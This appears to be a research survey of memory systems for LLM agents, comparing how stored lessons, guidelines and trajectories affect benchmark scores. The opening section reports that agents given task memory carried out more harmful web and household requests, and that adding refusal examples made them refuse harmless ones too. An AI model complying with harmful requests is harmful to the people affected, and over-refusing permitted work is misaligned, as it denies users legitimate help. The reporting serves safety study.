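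In one study, seven models received harmful requests with and without Agent Workflow Memory built in advance from ordinary web or household tasks. On three safety tests, all seven carried out more of these requests with the memory. The increases ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points on BrowserART, a test of harmful web tasks, and from 3 to 12 points on a household test.

Results were similar with ReasoningBank, which kept learning during the test. To check whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and expanded the agent's general instructions to the same length. These are the percentages of harmful BrowserART requests that the agents carried out:

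| Model | No memory | ReasoningBank | Longer instructions, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length accounts for little of the increase. The researchers attribute it to the content of the lessons, which describe how to complete tasks and rarely when to refuse them. This is plausible, and retrieving more lessons made GPT-4o less safe. But the control removed the lessons altogether, so it can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of being told to use past advice. In the earlier tests with damaged memories, ReasoningBank kept most of its benefit even when strings of symbols replaced the lessons. A similar test with harmful requests would show how much the content matters.

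Some of the increase may also reflect greater ability rather than less caution. An agent may fail to carry out a harmful request because it refuses, or because it tries and makes a mistake. Zhao and colleagues examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that memory had just helped the agent produce a valid command in up to 17% of them on BrowserART and between 18% and 39% on the household test. Most of the other cases involved ordinary procedures, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame.

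The decline in safety appeared early and did not reverse with further experience. When the memory also contained examples of the agent refusing harmful requests, the agent carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. As with the moving and cleaning chores, a refusal that was right for one request can look relevant to another that only sounds similar.

The agent could decide whether to accept a request before it reads its memory, so that advice on finishing tasks can't influence the decision. Some dangers become apparent only partway through a task, so the agent would also need a separate check before any action that could do serious harm.

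## How much memory helps, by model and by amount

Jayaram and colleagues found that the best number of guidelines to show an agent differed from model to model. They gave AppWorld agents between 12 and about 200 guidelines, using the IBM system that produced the faulty guideline on paged results.

### Merging lessons without dropping any

In this system, the same model runs the agent, writes the lessons and merges them. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 290 lessons from 147 attempts at AppWorld's training and development tasks, with 228 lessons coming from successes and 62 from failures.

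Similar lessons need some merging because agents keep rediscovering the same things, and near-duplicates crowd other advice out of the search results. The software groups similar lessons, and the model may merge two only if following one amounts to following the other. Each guideline has a support count, the number of lessons it came from, and these counts must add up to the original number of lessons. If the model leaves a lesson out, the software copies it over unchanged. DeepSeek's 290 lessons became 191 guidelines. Of these, 144 came from a single lesson each, and the other 47 covered the remaining 146 lessons.

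IBM added the check on the total after two bugs. One version of the software dropped the counts during merging, and another counted a lesson twice if the model listed it twice.

The agent receives either all the guidelines or a selection. The selection always includes a core set of guidelines, each with a support of at least three, plus guidelines whose source tasks resemble the new task.

### All the guidelines or a few

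These are the results on AppWorld's 168 normal tasks:

| Model | Guidelines in the prompt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | 79.8% |
| | 12, written as a short summary | 82.7% |
| | 19 | 83.9% |
| | 47, each with a support of at least two | 85.7% |
| | All 191 | 89.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | None | 39.9% |
| | Core of 24 | 53.6% |
| | About 29, selected for each task | 55.4% |
| | All 199 | 51.2% |

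DeepSeek improved with every increase in the number of guidelines. With all of them, it completed 80.4% of scenarios, up from 64.3%, and solved 72.9% of tasks on the challenge set, up from 60.4%. GPT-OSS-120B did best with a small selection of guidelines, although the full set gave it most of the same benefit.

Other models gained less. GPT-5.5 rose from 92.3% to 95.2% with all 207 of its guidelines, and Gemma-4-31B rose from 63.4% to 64.6% with 87. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without its 72 guidelines. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers tested only with a 12-rule summary, rose from 90.5% to 94.6%.

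Jayaram and colleagues attribute these differences to the models' ability. In their view, a strong model with room to improve can use the full set, a weak one needs a selection from it, GLM-5 has nothing left to gain, and Gemma is too weak to apply what it is given. But baseline accuracy doesn't predict how much a model will gain. Gemma started more than 20 points above GPT-OSS-120B, which gained 11.3 points from its full set. In CUGA, an IBM assistant that uses the same memory software, GLM-5.3-Flash started at 87.8%, about the same as GLM-5, and reached 93.2% with 164 guidelines.

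Each model also wrote its own guidelines, so a model may gain little because its guidelines are poor or because it doesn't use them well. Giving every model the same guidelines would help distinguish these causes.

### How much identical runs differ

The researchers fixed the random seed and set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token. But about 32 of the 168 tasks still changed outcome between identical DeepSeek runs, though the total hardly changed. Comparing one run with memory to one without can therefore suggest gains and regressions that are due only to chance, as in the tests with 33 puzzles.

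Other agents' results also vary between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) reports that 11.5% of web-programming tasks changed outcome between two runs of one model at temperature zero, and 12.7% did with another model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that agents' scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points over ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation.

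Jayaram and colleagues treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, but that threshold may be too low. If each of 32 changes is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the difference between two totals has a standard deviation of √32, or about 5.7 tasks. A gap of more than five would then appear by chance over a third of the time.

By this standard, the full sets clearly helped two models. DeepSeek solved 16 more normal tasks and 52 more challenge tasks, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 19 more normal tasks. The evidence that GPT-OSS-120B does better with fewer guidelines is much weaker. It solved seven more tasks with a selection of about 29 guidelines than with all 199, based on two runs with the selection and one with the full set. The selection was also the best of four set-ups compared on the test tasks themselves, so its score probably includes some luck.

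IBM's first test of memory in CUGA, on 50 tasks, showed no significant benefit, but a bug had kept the agent from saving any new memories. After IBM fixed the bug, GPT-4.1's score rose from 71.0% to 72.4% on AppWorld and from 51.7% to 55.8% on retail tasks from τ-Bench. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

### Lessons that came up only once

The 12-rule summary came from IBM's first merging prompt, which asked for a small set of highly relevant rules. The rules read well, but DeepSeek solved only five more tasks with them than without memory. Jayaram and colleagues attribute the better result with all 191 guidelines to the 144 that each came from a single lesson. A model writing a summary tends to drop such lessons because each came up only once.

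A lesson from one attempt can be useful. In IBM's watsonx Orchestrate, a platform for business assistants, an agent submitted an expense claim twice because it had not first converted the receipt from the HEIC image format. The system saved a guideline to convert receipts in unsupported formats before submitting. When another employee's receipt was a TIFF, the agent converted it to PDF and submitted the claim once. This is only one example, but duplicate claims are costly, and a general summary might well leave out receipt formats.

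The intermediate results suggest that one-off lessons account for less than half of the benefit. With the 47 guidelines that had support of two or more, DeepSeek solved ten more tasks than it did without memory. Adding the 144 one-off guidelines let it solve another six. The summary may therefore also have lost useful detail from the repeated lessons. Both differences are small, so the exact share is uncertain.

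Short summaries can perform well. Opus 4.6 had only its 12 rules, yet its results on the challenge set work out to an increase from about 73% to 83%. Nobody has tested whether it would do better with a full set.

When distilling lessons, it is safer to keep one-off lessons in the store and decide later which ones to show, because a summary that replaces its sources loses what it leaves out. The selection can then change with the task or the model, but it still needs a good rule. On AppWorld, the similarity between a task and its retrieved guidelines did not predict which tasks would benefit. It averaged 0.463 for tasks that improved and 0.468 for tasks that got worse.

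### Gains by difficulty

AppWorld labels its tasks by difficulty. These are the percentages solved without memory and with each model's best memory set-up:

| Model and test set | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, normal | 93.0 → 94.7 | 81.2 → 97.9 | 66.7 → 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, normal | 66.7 → 82.5 | 35.4 → 56.2 | 19.1 → 31.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, challenge | 73.6 → 95.8 | 72.0 → 78.0 | 73.3 → 83.1 |

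Jayaram and colleagues conclude that memory mostly turns near misses into successes. They say that capable models gain most on medium tasks, and that a weak model still cannot solve hard tasks. DeepSeek fits this description, since half of the 16 additional tasks it solved were medium, but Opus gained least on medium tasks.

With memory, GPT-OSS-120B gained almost equally at every difficulty level, solving nine more easy tasks, ten more medium ones and eight more hard ones. But it still rarely solved every variant of a hard task, so its scenario score on hard tasks rose only from one of 21 scenarios to two.

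### Comparing each system with its own baseline

IBM's system initially appeared to beat ACE by a wide margin. With DeepSeek, it solved 89.3% of the normal tasks, compared with 80.4% for ACE. But ACE uses a different agent, with its own prompt template and longer worked examples, and that agent scored lower even without memory:

| Model, agent and memory | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
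| DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE's agent, no memory | 72.0% | 221,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE's agent, 106 ACE lessons | 80.4% | 634,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard agent, no memory | 79.8% | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, standard agent, all 191 guidelines | 89.3% | 263,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ACE's agent, full ACE playbook | 54.8% | 777,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, standard agent, no memory | 39.9% | 110,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, standard agent, all 199 guidelines | 51.2% | 166,000 |
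| GPT-OSS-120B, standard agent, about 29 guidelines | 55.4% | 116,000 |

ACE added 8.4 points to its own baseline and IBM's guidelines added 9.5 to theirs, a difference of about two tasks. On scenarios, ACE added 16.2 points and IBM's guidelines added 16.1. Nearly all of the original lead therefore came from the underlying agents rather than their memories.

The comparison on GPT-OSS-120B still has this problem, because ACE's agent has no reported score without memory. The two systems reached about the same accuracy, but if ACE's agent started from a lower score, its playbook raised accuracy more.

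The difference in token use is clearer. With DeepSeek, ACE added 413,000 tokens per task, while IBM's full set added 115,000, or roughly 6,000 for each of about 19 steps. Nearly all of the extra tokens are input, because the agent rereads the guidelines at every step. The 47 guidelines with a support of two or more raised DeepSeek's token use by 27% and its score by 5.9 points, while the full set raised token use by 78% and the score by 9.5 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, selecting guidelines kept token use within about 5% of the baseline.

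Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared memory systems on six sequences of related tasks, such as answering questions about an unfamiliar database. They also ran each system with its memory reset before every task, and measured

improvement = (score with memory − score with resets) ÷ (maximum score − score with resets)

With GPT-5.4, the results were:

| Memory | Share of possible improvement | Cost of a full run |
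|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes kept by the model | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history had the highest figure of any system, 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history did better than ACE and the notes, but Mem0 did as well as the full history. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved slightly more with notes (9.4%) than with its full history (6.2%), though the margins of error overlap. Most of the sequences have only tens of tasks, and an agent that works for months would build up too much history to keep in full.

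### Reading another model's memory

If a memory helps only the model that wrote it, an organisation has to rebuild it whenever it changes models. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested whether memories are limited in this way, using Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 on 97 simulated banking conversations. In each conversation, the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents.

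Each model tried every task four times. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule stating when to do what. The researchers then froze both memories and gave each model the other's. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Model | No memory | Own memory, fourth attempt | Other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
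| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 49.5% | 31.4% |

Both models improved with the other's memory, and Mistral did slightly better with Sonnet's rules than with its own. Sonnet had learned to solve 49 tasks that Mistral never solved without memory. With Sonnet's rules, Mistral succeeded in about 31% of its attempts at those tasks. The rate in the other direction was 32%, but on only seven tasks, which is weak evidence that transfer works equally well both ways.

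The rules came from corrections on the same 97 tasks that the second model then attempted, so the result shows that one model can apply another's rules to familiar situations, but it gives little evidence about new tasks. Neither model did clearly better than its baseline in the first round, even though the growing memory already held rules from other tasks. Mistral also learned less when told only whether it had succeeded, averaging 10.3% over the four attempts, compared with 17.0% with corrections. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once.

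Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MemCollab* that using another model's memory can also lower a model's scores. Across two mathematics tests and two programming tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.1% without memory, 59.8% with its own memory and 55.0% with memory from the larger Qwen2.5-32B. They suggest that a memory mixes knowledge of the task with habits that suit the model that wrote it. This may explain why the banking test differed, since its rules stated what to do in a given situation and did not depend on a style of reasoning. Small models also had mixed results with larger models' cheatsheets in the Dynamic Cheatsheet tests.

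MemCollab has a model compare a good attempt at a problem with weaker ones, then write down what to do and what to avoid. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 67.5% when all the attempts were its own and 71.6% when they came from both it and a second model. Most of its improvement over ordinary memory came from comparing attempts rather than from adding the second model.

Other evidence on sharing memories between models is moderately positive. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that memories from other models helped coding agents, though less than the agents' own memories did. Agents also benefited more as the pool of memories grew, even though they retrieved only three for each task, so a larger store can help without making the prompt longer. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) reports that memories for recognising unanswerable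 questions transferred more reliably between models than between sets of questions.

### Choosing and ordering the tasks

An agent may not need to learn from every task available. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning What to Learn* that ACE performed as well on AppWorld with a carefully selected subset of about 30% of the training tasks as with the full set. They expected redundant or very easy tasks to add little, which fits how often lessons repeat in IBM's data. But a task that yields a useful one-off lesson may be hard to recognise before the agent has tried it.

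They also found that task order measurably affects what the agent learns. The ACE playbooks that Pham and colleagues built from the same tasks in different orders also gave very different scores. But it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the order, because ACE runs also vary by chance.

Choosing which tasks to learn from can help when the system optimises a prompt instead of building a memory. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) describes a version of the prompt optimiser GEPA that selects which failures to learn from. Selection alone raised scores by 1.4 points on WebArena's GitLab tasks and 8.9 points on AppWorld. On AppWorld, a simple numerical rule worked about as well as having a model choose the failures, probably because AppWorld's tests already give clear feedback.

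### Recent models on long sequences of work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes an exam of 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments that build on one another. In one task, an engineer's assistant reviews fixes for a processor design, then reuses its findings to test the chip, patch it and write notices for customers. The agent can keep memories and skills throughout the exam. It must pass each assignment to reach the next, and any it doesn't reach count as failures.

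Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of the 17 combinations of model and agent software, passing 42.2% of assignments with one submission each. In a separate run that allowed one revision after feedback, it passed 47.7% and completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. Between the two runs, Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 27.0% to 40.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 27.8% to 33.2%. The median increase across the 17 combinations was 5.3 percentage points.

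A second submission would help even an agent that remembered nothing between tasks, so these increases don't measure what memory adds. The exam's developers note that isolating the effect of retained knowledge would require a matching run with memory reset before each task. When they could revise, the same six models averaged 28.2% in one agent program and 16.8% in another, so the software clearly matters. But the programs may differ in more than how they store experience.

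Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has a baseline closer to this and tests newer models. Agents play an obscure board game repeatedly and keep notes, and Epoch AI compares their scores after ten playthroughs with scores from separate runs of only two. When the benchmark launched in mid-2026, Epoch AI found no sign that models had become better at learning as they played. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives in one setting with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models achieved two to three more. Epoch AI also reports that more capable models take better notes, so some of the weak results for self-written memories may be due to the older models tested.

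## Designs that keep both trajectories and lessons

An agent can't check its lessons against the trajectories they came from if it hasn't kept those trajectories. In 2023, ExpeL put retrieved trajectories and lessons in the same prompt, but it did not connect a lesson to the trajectories behind it. Several designs from 2026 do, by linking each lesson to its source, by writing a lesson from stored trajectories only when the agent needs one, or by consolidating lessons later with the original trajectories still available.

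### WikiTrace: lessons linked to their source

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, describe WikiTrace, which they released in November 2026. It builds its memory once, from a fixed set of past attempts, and keeps three linked layers for each one:

1. The software saves the raw trajectory unchanged, with its outcome.
2. A model writes a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed. For a success, the summary lists the key decisions and the observations that support them. For a failure, it lists likely causes.
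3. In the same call, the model writes up to three lessons. Each states what to do, when it applies, which attempt it came from and whether that attempt succeeded.

WikiTrace never merges, edits or deletes a lesson, so lessons may repeat or contradict one another. For a new task, the agent receives all of them, along with a list of the three most similar past attempts. The summaries and trajectories are in read-only files that the agent can search. Its instructions are to open the source of a lesson in any of these cases:

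- the lesson lacks a detail the agent needs
- the lesson came from a failed attempt
- the lesson disagrees with another one
- an action has just failed

### What caused 355 failures

Lee and colleagues designed WikiTrace after studying how memory makes agents fail. They collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. The runs came from five memory systems, including WikiTrace itself. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they first diverged and chose a cause:

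| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong lesson or other memory item | 70 |
| It applied a valid item to a task the item didn't cover | 41 |
| It misread or stretched a valid item | 45 |
| It followed a valid item when memory held a better one | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

In the first four groups, which contain 184 failures (52%), the agent followed something in its memory. Many of the other failures probably come from ordinary variation between runs. The judge relied heavily on the agent's stated reasoning, so it may have missed some influences and wrongly attributed some failures to lessons.

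Wrong rules caused 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of the 68 with Agent Workflow Memory. With Agent Workflow Memory, the agent more often misread a workflow or used it for the wrong task.

In ALFWorld chores that require examining an object under a lamp, the agent must hold the object while the lamp is on. One of ExpeL's wrong rules was that the task also ends if the object is beside the lit lamp. An agent following this rule turned on a lamp next to a vase, declared the task complete and failed. The rule was contradicted by one of the attempts used to derive it, in which the lamp had been on beside a pencil for several turns and the task ended only when the agent picked the pencil up.

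A lesson's source helps less when the lesson is valid but irrelevant to the current task. ReasoningBank had a lesson about answering contacts who ask for information by text. In an AppWorld task, a contact named Ronald asked the agent to place an Amazon order and send him a payment request. The agent did both, then cited the lesson and texted him a confirmation. The task's tests allowed no new phone records, so the agent failed. The lesson's source would have shown only that it came from a different kind of request.

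### How much the links add

The main tests used DeepSeek-V4-Flash on eight sets of tasks from ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, AppWorld, a customer-service test and PlanCraft, a test of crafting items in Minecraft. These are the average scores over three trials:

| Memory | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| ExpeL | 80.3 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the links | 87.0 |
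| WikiTrace | 90.2 |

The lessons alone account for 7.5 points of WikiTrace's 10.7-point gain, and the links account for the other 3.2. PlanCraft contributes about half of each amount. Scores on PlanCraft's unfamiliar items varied by 8 to 11 points between trials, so the size of the links' benefit is uncertain. WikiTrace still had the highest score on all eight sets. The comparison with ExpeL is weaker because the researchers left out ExpeL's repeated attempts and worked examples to give every system the same input.

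Regression was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links. Rerunning the agent without memory gave 9.7% by chance alone. Both versions of the memory therefore made the agent more reliable on tasks it could usually solve, even though some individual lessons did harm. Without memory, the agent usually solved 649 of the 821 tasks. Per trial, it failed about 39 of those with the lessons alone and 26 with the links. Of the 172 tasks it usually failed, it solved 98 with the lessons alone and 113 with the links.

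Lee and colleagues attribute these differences to the source records, but the linked version also included instructions to question its lessons. In the three text-based environments, it did better than the unlinked version even in runs where it opened no source, and it reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the instructions. Testing a version with the same instructions but no source records would help separate the two effects.

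The agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. The best evidence for the links is that they helped most when the agent did this after a problem or a doubt about a lesson. In those runs, it scored 10.4 points higher than the unlinked version on the same tasks, compared with 3.7 points when nothing had gone wrong. The lead was largest, at 17.3 points, when the agent was looking for one specific fact after a failed action, such as the format of a command.

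Links also made lessons from failures somewhat safer. On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, lessons from failures alone were more useful than lessons from successes alone, and using both worked best. Links reduced the regression rate of failure lessons from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft and from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld. This fits the credit problem, which is worse for failures.

WikiTrace cost 1.17 times as much per task as using its lessons alone. It avoids drift because it never rewrites anything, and it gives the agent a way to catch a wrong lesson, but the agent still has to decide to check. Scale is a more serious limitation because all the lessons have to fit in the prompt. The memories in these tests came from only 38 to 54 attempts and contained at most 162 lessons. After thousands of tasks, the agent would have to retrieve a selection, which might include a wrong lesson but not the one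 that contradicts it.

### AdaMEM: lessons written for the current step

AdaMEM, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ADAMEM*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, stores successful trajectories and no lessons. Each step of a trajectory has its own entry, with an embedding of the situation as its search key. The entry contains the situation, the action the agent took and the rest of the trajectory. On a new task, each step goes as follows:

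1. The agent reads the situation *s*, proposes an action and decides whether to consult its memory.
2. If it decides not to, the proposed action goes ahead.
3. Otherwise, the software retrieves records *E* from similar situations, and the model writes a strategy *z* of one to three points, drawn from π(*z* | *s*, *E*).
4. The model then chooses its action again, from π(*a* | *s*, *z*).

Here π is the frozen model. The strategy lasts for one step in the high-effort version, while in the low-effort version it stays in the prompt until the agent asks for a new one. The retrieval variant of Dynamic Cheatsheet also writes advice after seeing the task, but AdaMEM can write new advice partway through and never stores any of it. In one ALFWorld task, the agent's strategy was to look for a bar of soap in the cabinets. After finding nothing, it judged the strategy outdated and wrote a new one that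 directed it to the countertop.

The table shows scores for the low-effort version. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, except on WebShop, where it used a 7-billion-parameter model trained for that test.

| Memory | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, unfamiliar rooms | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 46.8 | 71.4 | 39.7 |
| ReasoningBank | 49.3 | 51.2 | 68.6 | 40.5 |
| Synapse | 52.1 | 52.2 | 65.4 | 40.4 |
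| AdaMEM | 54.0 | 58.2 | 74.2 | 41.1 |

The HotpotQA differences are small enough to be due to chance. On WebShop, the two older designs lowered the score. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that these designs search only at the start, when the agent sees just the shop's home page, so they often retrieve irrelevant records. AdaMEM can search again once the agent has product results to compare.

Another test on ALFWorld's familiar rooms shows what the trajectories and strategies each contribute. The agent had to refresh its guidance at every step:

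| What guides each step | Success | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 2,100 |
| A strategy written without any records | 34.8% | 3,900 |
| Retrieved records | 59.3% | 3,800 |
| A strategy written from retrieved records | 65.5% | 6,000 |

The records add 14 points. Turning them into a strategy adds about six more, but this second gain is less certain because the margins of error are three to five points. Strategies written without records did more harm than good, often because the model had misunderstood the environment.

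The same test also shows AdaMEM's main weakness, which is that an agent won't look for a better plan if it doesn't recognise that its current one is failing. When the high-effort version could choose when to consult its memory, it did so at about a third of steps and succeeded on 54.5% of tasks, 11 percentage points lower than when it had to consult memory every time. In one failed run, it blamed its lack of progress on an incomplete search and never asked for a new strategy. WikiTrace has the same weakness.

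Writing a short strategy also lets the agent use more records. As the number of retrieved records rose from one to 16, AdaMEM's success rate rose from 54% to 64%, while Synapse's fell from 52.1% to 47.8%, probably because whole trajectories crowded its prompt. ReasoningBank improved by 9.5 points, almost as much as AdaMEM.

AdaMEM's trajectories also helped another model. In unfamiliar ALFWorld rooms, Gemma 3 27B solved 37.6% of tasks without memory and 49.5% with strategies it wrote from the Qwen model's trajectories. It solved 44.8% with lessons Qwen had written and only 30.6% with the raw trajectories.

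The paper also tests optional fine-tuning, after which the model is no longer frozen. The training data are strategies that changed the agent's next action during a successful attempt. Fine-tuning raised the success rate in familiar ALFWorld rooms from 54.5% to 59.8%. Selecting strategies this way only roughly addresses the credit problem, because the changed action may not be what made the attempt succeed.

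AdaMEM discards its strategies, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as the temporary guidance in the anti-persistence design. It also learns nothing from failures and depends on having stored similar situations. The tests used 1,596 successful trajectories for ALFWorld and 7,150 for WebShop, all collected in advance, so the results don't show how the design would perform as an agent added its own successes.

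### Changing who consolidates and when

Other systems keep their lessons but change how consolidation works. *Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *From Player to Master* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) train a separate model for consolidation. Hippocam, the system in *Use and Disuse*, uses prompts instead and lets the agent reopen whatever it has condensed.

| System | Trained part | Frozen parts | When it consolidates | Original records |
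|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dreamer | Consolidator | Agent, first-draft writer, search | Every 8 or 10 sessions in the main text-world tests | Open to the consolidator only |
| MemoPilot | Memory writer | Game player | After every game | Not kept for later updates |
| Hippocam | None | All models | When a piece of work ends or the context fills up | Open to the agent |

### Auto-Dreamer

Auto-Dreamer, released in May 2026, separates fast note-taking from slower consolidation:

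1. After each session, a frozen model writes new entries, which may be facts or procedures, and links them to the trajectory. It doesn't see the older entries.
2. After a set number of sessions, the software gathers a region *R* of the memory. This contains all the entries written since the last consolidation, plus any older ones the agent retrieved during that time.
3. The consolidator reads these entries, opens their source trajectories where needed, and writes a replacement set *S*.
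4. The software removes the old region and adds the new set, so that memory *B* becomes (*B* \ *R*) ∪ *S*.

Entries outside the region stay word for word. Inside it, information survives only if the consolidator writes it again.

Ye and colleagues trained the consolidator with reinforcement learning. It writes several replacement sets for the same region, the frozen agent tries a group of tasks with each, and training makes the more successful kinds of set more likely. The reward for a set is

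*r* = U(*S*) + α × [U(*S*) − average U(*S* with some entries hidden)]

where U is the agent's average score and α is a weight. If the agent scores 60% with the full set and an average of 50% when random entries are hidden, the term in brackets is +10 points. It is close to zero if the entries duplicate one another and negative if they do harm. Like Pham and colleagues' test of lesson blocks, this measures the effect of lessons directly instead of asking a model to judge them.

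The memory started empty and grew as the agent worked. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Memory | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 | 30.8 | 44.6 |
| Best competing system | 34.1 | 58.4 | 52.0 |
| Auto-Dreamer, untrained consolidator | 31.4 | 59.2 | 46.6 |
| Auto-Dreamer, trained consolidator | 41.1 | 60.2 | 52.3 |

Training helped most on ScienceWorld, which supplied all the training data. It also raised the WebArena score by 5.7 points, which suggests that some of the skill transfers. However, Agent Workflow Memory did about as well on WebArena with a memory of similar size.

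Most of the compression came from replacing whole regions of the memory, not from training the consolidator. On ScienceWorld, the memory reached 61,679 tokens without consolidation, 5,700 with the untrained consolidator and 6,947 with the trained one. Training improved the consolidator's choice of what to keep.

In one ScienceWorld task about animal lifespans, consolidating the memory repaired bad notes. The agent had contradictory entries about which animal lives longest, and an incorrect instruction to focus on both an adult and a baby elephant. It tried to select an "adult adult elephant", which didn't exist, and repeated the command 16 times. With the consolidated memory, which included advice to compare the animals listed, it finished in three steps.

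Consolidation also removed details the agent needed. In an ALFWorld task with an alarm clock on one desk and a lamp on another, the trained consolidator's memory contained only general steps for examining an object, and the agent kept searching at the wrong desk. The untrained consolidator kept more locations and did better on this type of task. On the other five types, the trained version scored 65.8% and the untrained version 60.9%.

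Access to the source trajectories should let the consolidator restore lost details, but entries could still drift over repeated rewrites. Each entry the agent retrieves joins the next region to be consolidated, so the consolidator rewrites the most frequently used entries most often. During training, it worked only on first-draft entries, never on its own output, so the reward did not penalise damage that builds up over many rewrites. The main scores are also averages over the whole stream of tasks, which could hide a decline near the end. On ScienceWorld, consolidating after every session lowered the score, as did waiting for 20 sessions.

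### MemoPilot

MemoPilot, from June 2026, trains the memory writer for a frozen model that plays games against the same opponent. After game *t*, the writer reads the record of the game, *eₜ*, and the previous memory, and rewrites the whole memory:

*mₜ* = G(*eₜ*, *mₜ₋₁*)

The memory is at most 512 tokens long. It contains an analysis of the opponent, a list of current beliefs with the confidence in each, and instructions for the next game.

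Training scores each memory in a group by the result of the next game minus the group's average result. For example, if four memories lead to results of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 1, so the first scores +2 and training makes memories like it more likely.

Cai and colleagues tested MemoPilot on rock-paper-scissors and a form of poker. Scores are rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round match, and chips won in a pair of poker games with the same cards. These are averages over five games, with Qwen2.5-14B as the player:

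| What the player reads | Rock-paper-scissors | Poker |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| Full history | 0.02 | −1.22 |
| The opponent's actual strategy | 0.75 | −0.48 |
| A counter-strategy written by people | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Memory from an untrained Qwen2.5-14B | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| Memory from MemoPilot | 3.28 | 2.03 |

The player did much better with MemoPilot's notes than with a correct description of its opponent's strategy. The frozen player seems to have trouble turning facts into moves, so it benefits from advice it can act on directly. MemoPilot also helped Qwen3-235B, a much larger player that was not used in its training.

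The setting favours MemoPilot, however. The opponents were copies of Qwen2.5-14B with written strategies, and the researchers trained a separate writer for each game, which could learn what kinds of opponent to expect. In a test closer to ordinary work, MemoPilot raised accuracy from 69.5% to 73.5% on database questions and from 50.0% to 56.3% on data-science programming. The test had 160 tasks in all, so those gains could easily be due to chance.

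MemoPilot mainly addresses poor curation, and its tests are too short to rule out drift. The longest test lasted ten games, while the ScienceWorld memory in Zhang, Lin and colleagues' experiments improved for about 20 updates before it declined. When the poker opponent changed every two games, MemoPilot's average score fell from 2.03 to 1.21 because the writer was slow to discard conclusions that no longer applied. MemoPilot also keeps no record of earlier games to check those conclusions against.

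The training method may add to this risk. It rewards each memory by the result of the next game, so the writer isn't directly rewarded for keeping advice that might matter only much later. Rewarding each memory by all later games worked much worse, with a poker score of only 0.61, because later results contain more luck.

### Hippocam

Hippocam, from October 2026, treats the agent's whole history as its memory. One model tracks the agent's current purposes, which can be nested, such as cleaning an apple to put it in the fridge. When the agent completes or abandons one, a second model replaces the messages about it with a summary of the results and lessons. A third model later condenses older summaries together, so details the agent doesn't use are gradually lost.

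The original messages remain in a tree beneath their summaries. The agent can open a summary to see the messages it replaced, and continue down one level at a time until it has enough detail. The agent can therefore recover details lost through repeated rewriting, provided it realises that something is missing.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hippocam raised ALFWorld success from 78.4% to 97.8%, the same as ACE. It raised the average ScienceWorld score from 66.9% to 81.9%, but ACE reached 91.9%. Hippocam transferred better than ACE to new tasks. With a memory built only from household tasks, it scored 78.9% on a set of ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 62.7% for ACE and 48.8% without memory. Hippocam did not improve further when it kept learning during those ScienceWorld tasks, scoring 75.1%.

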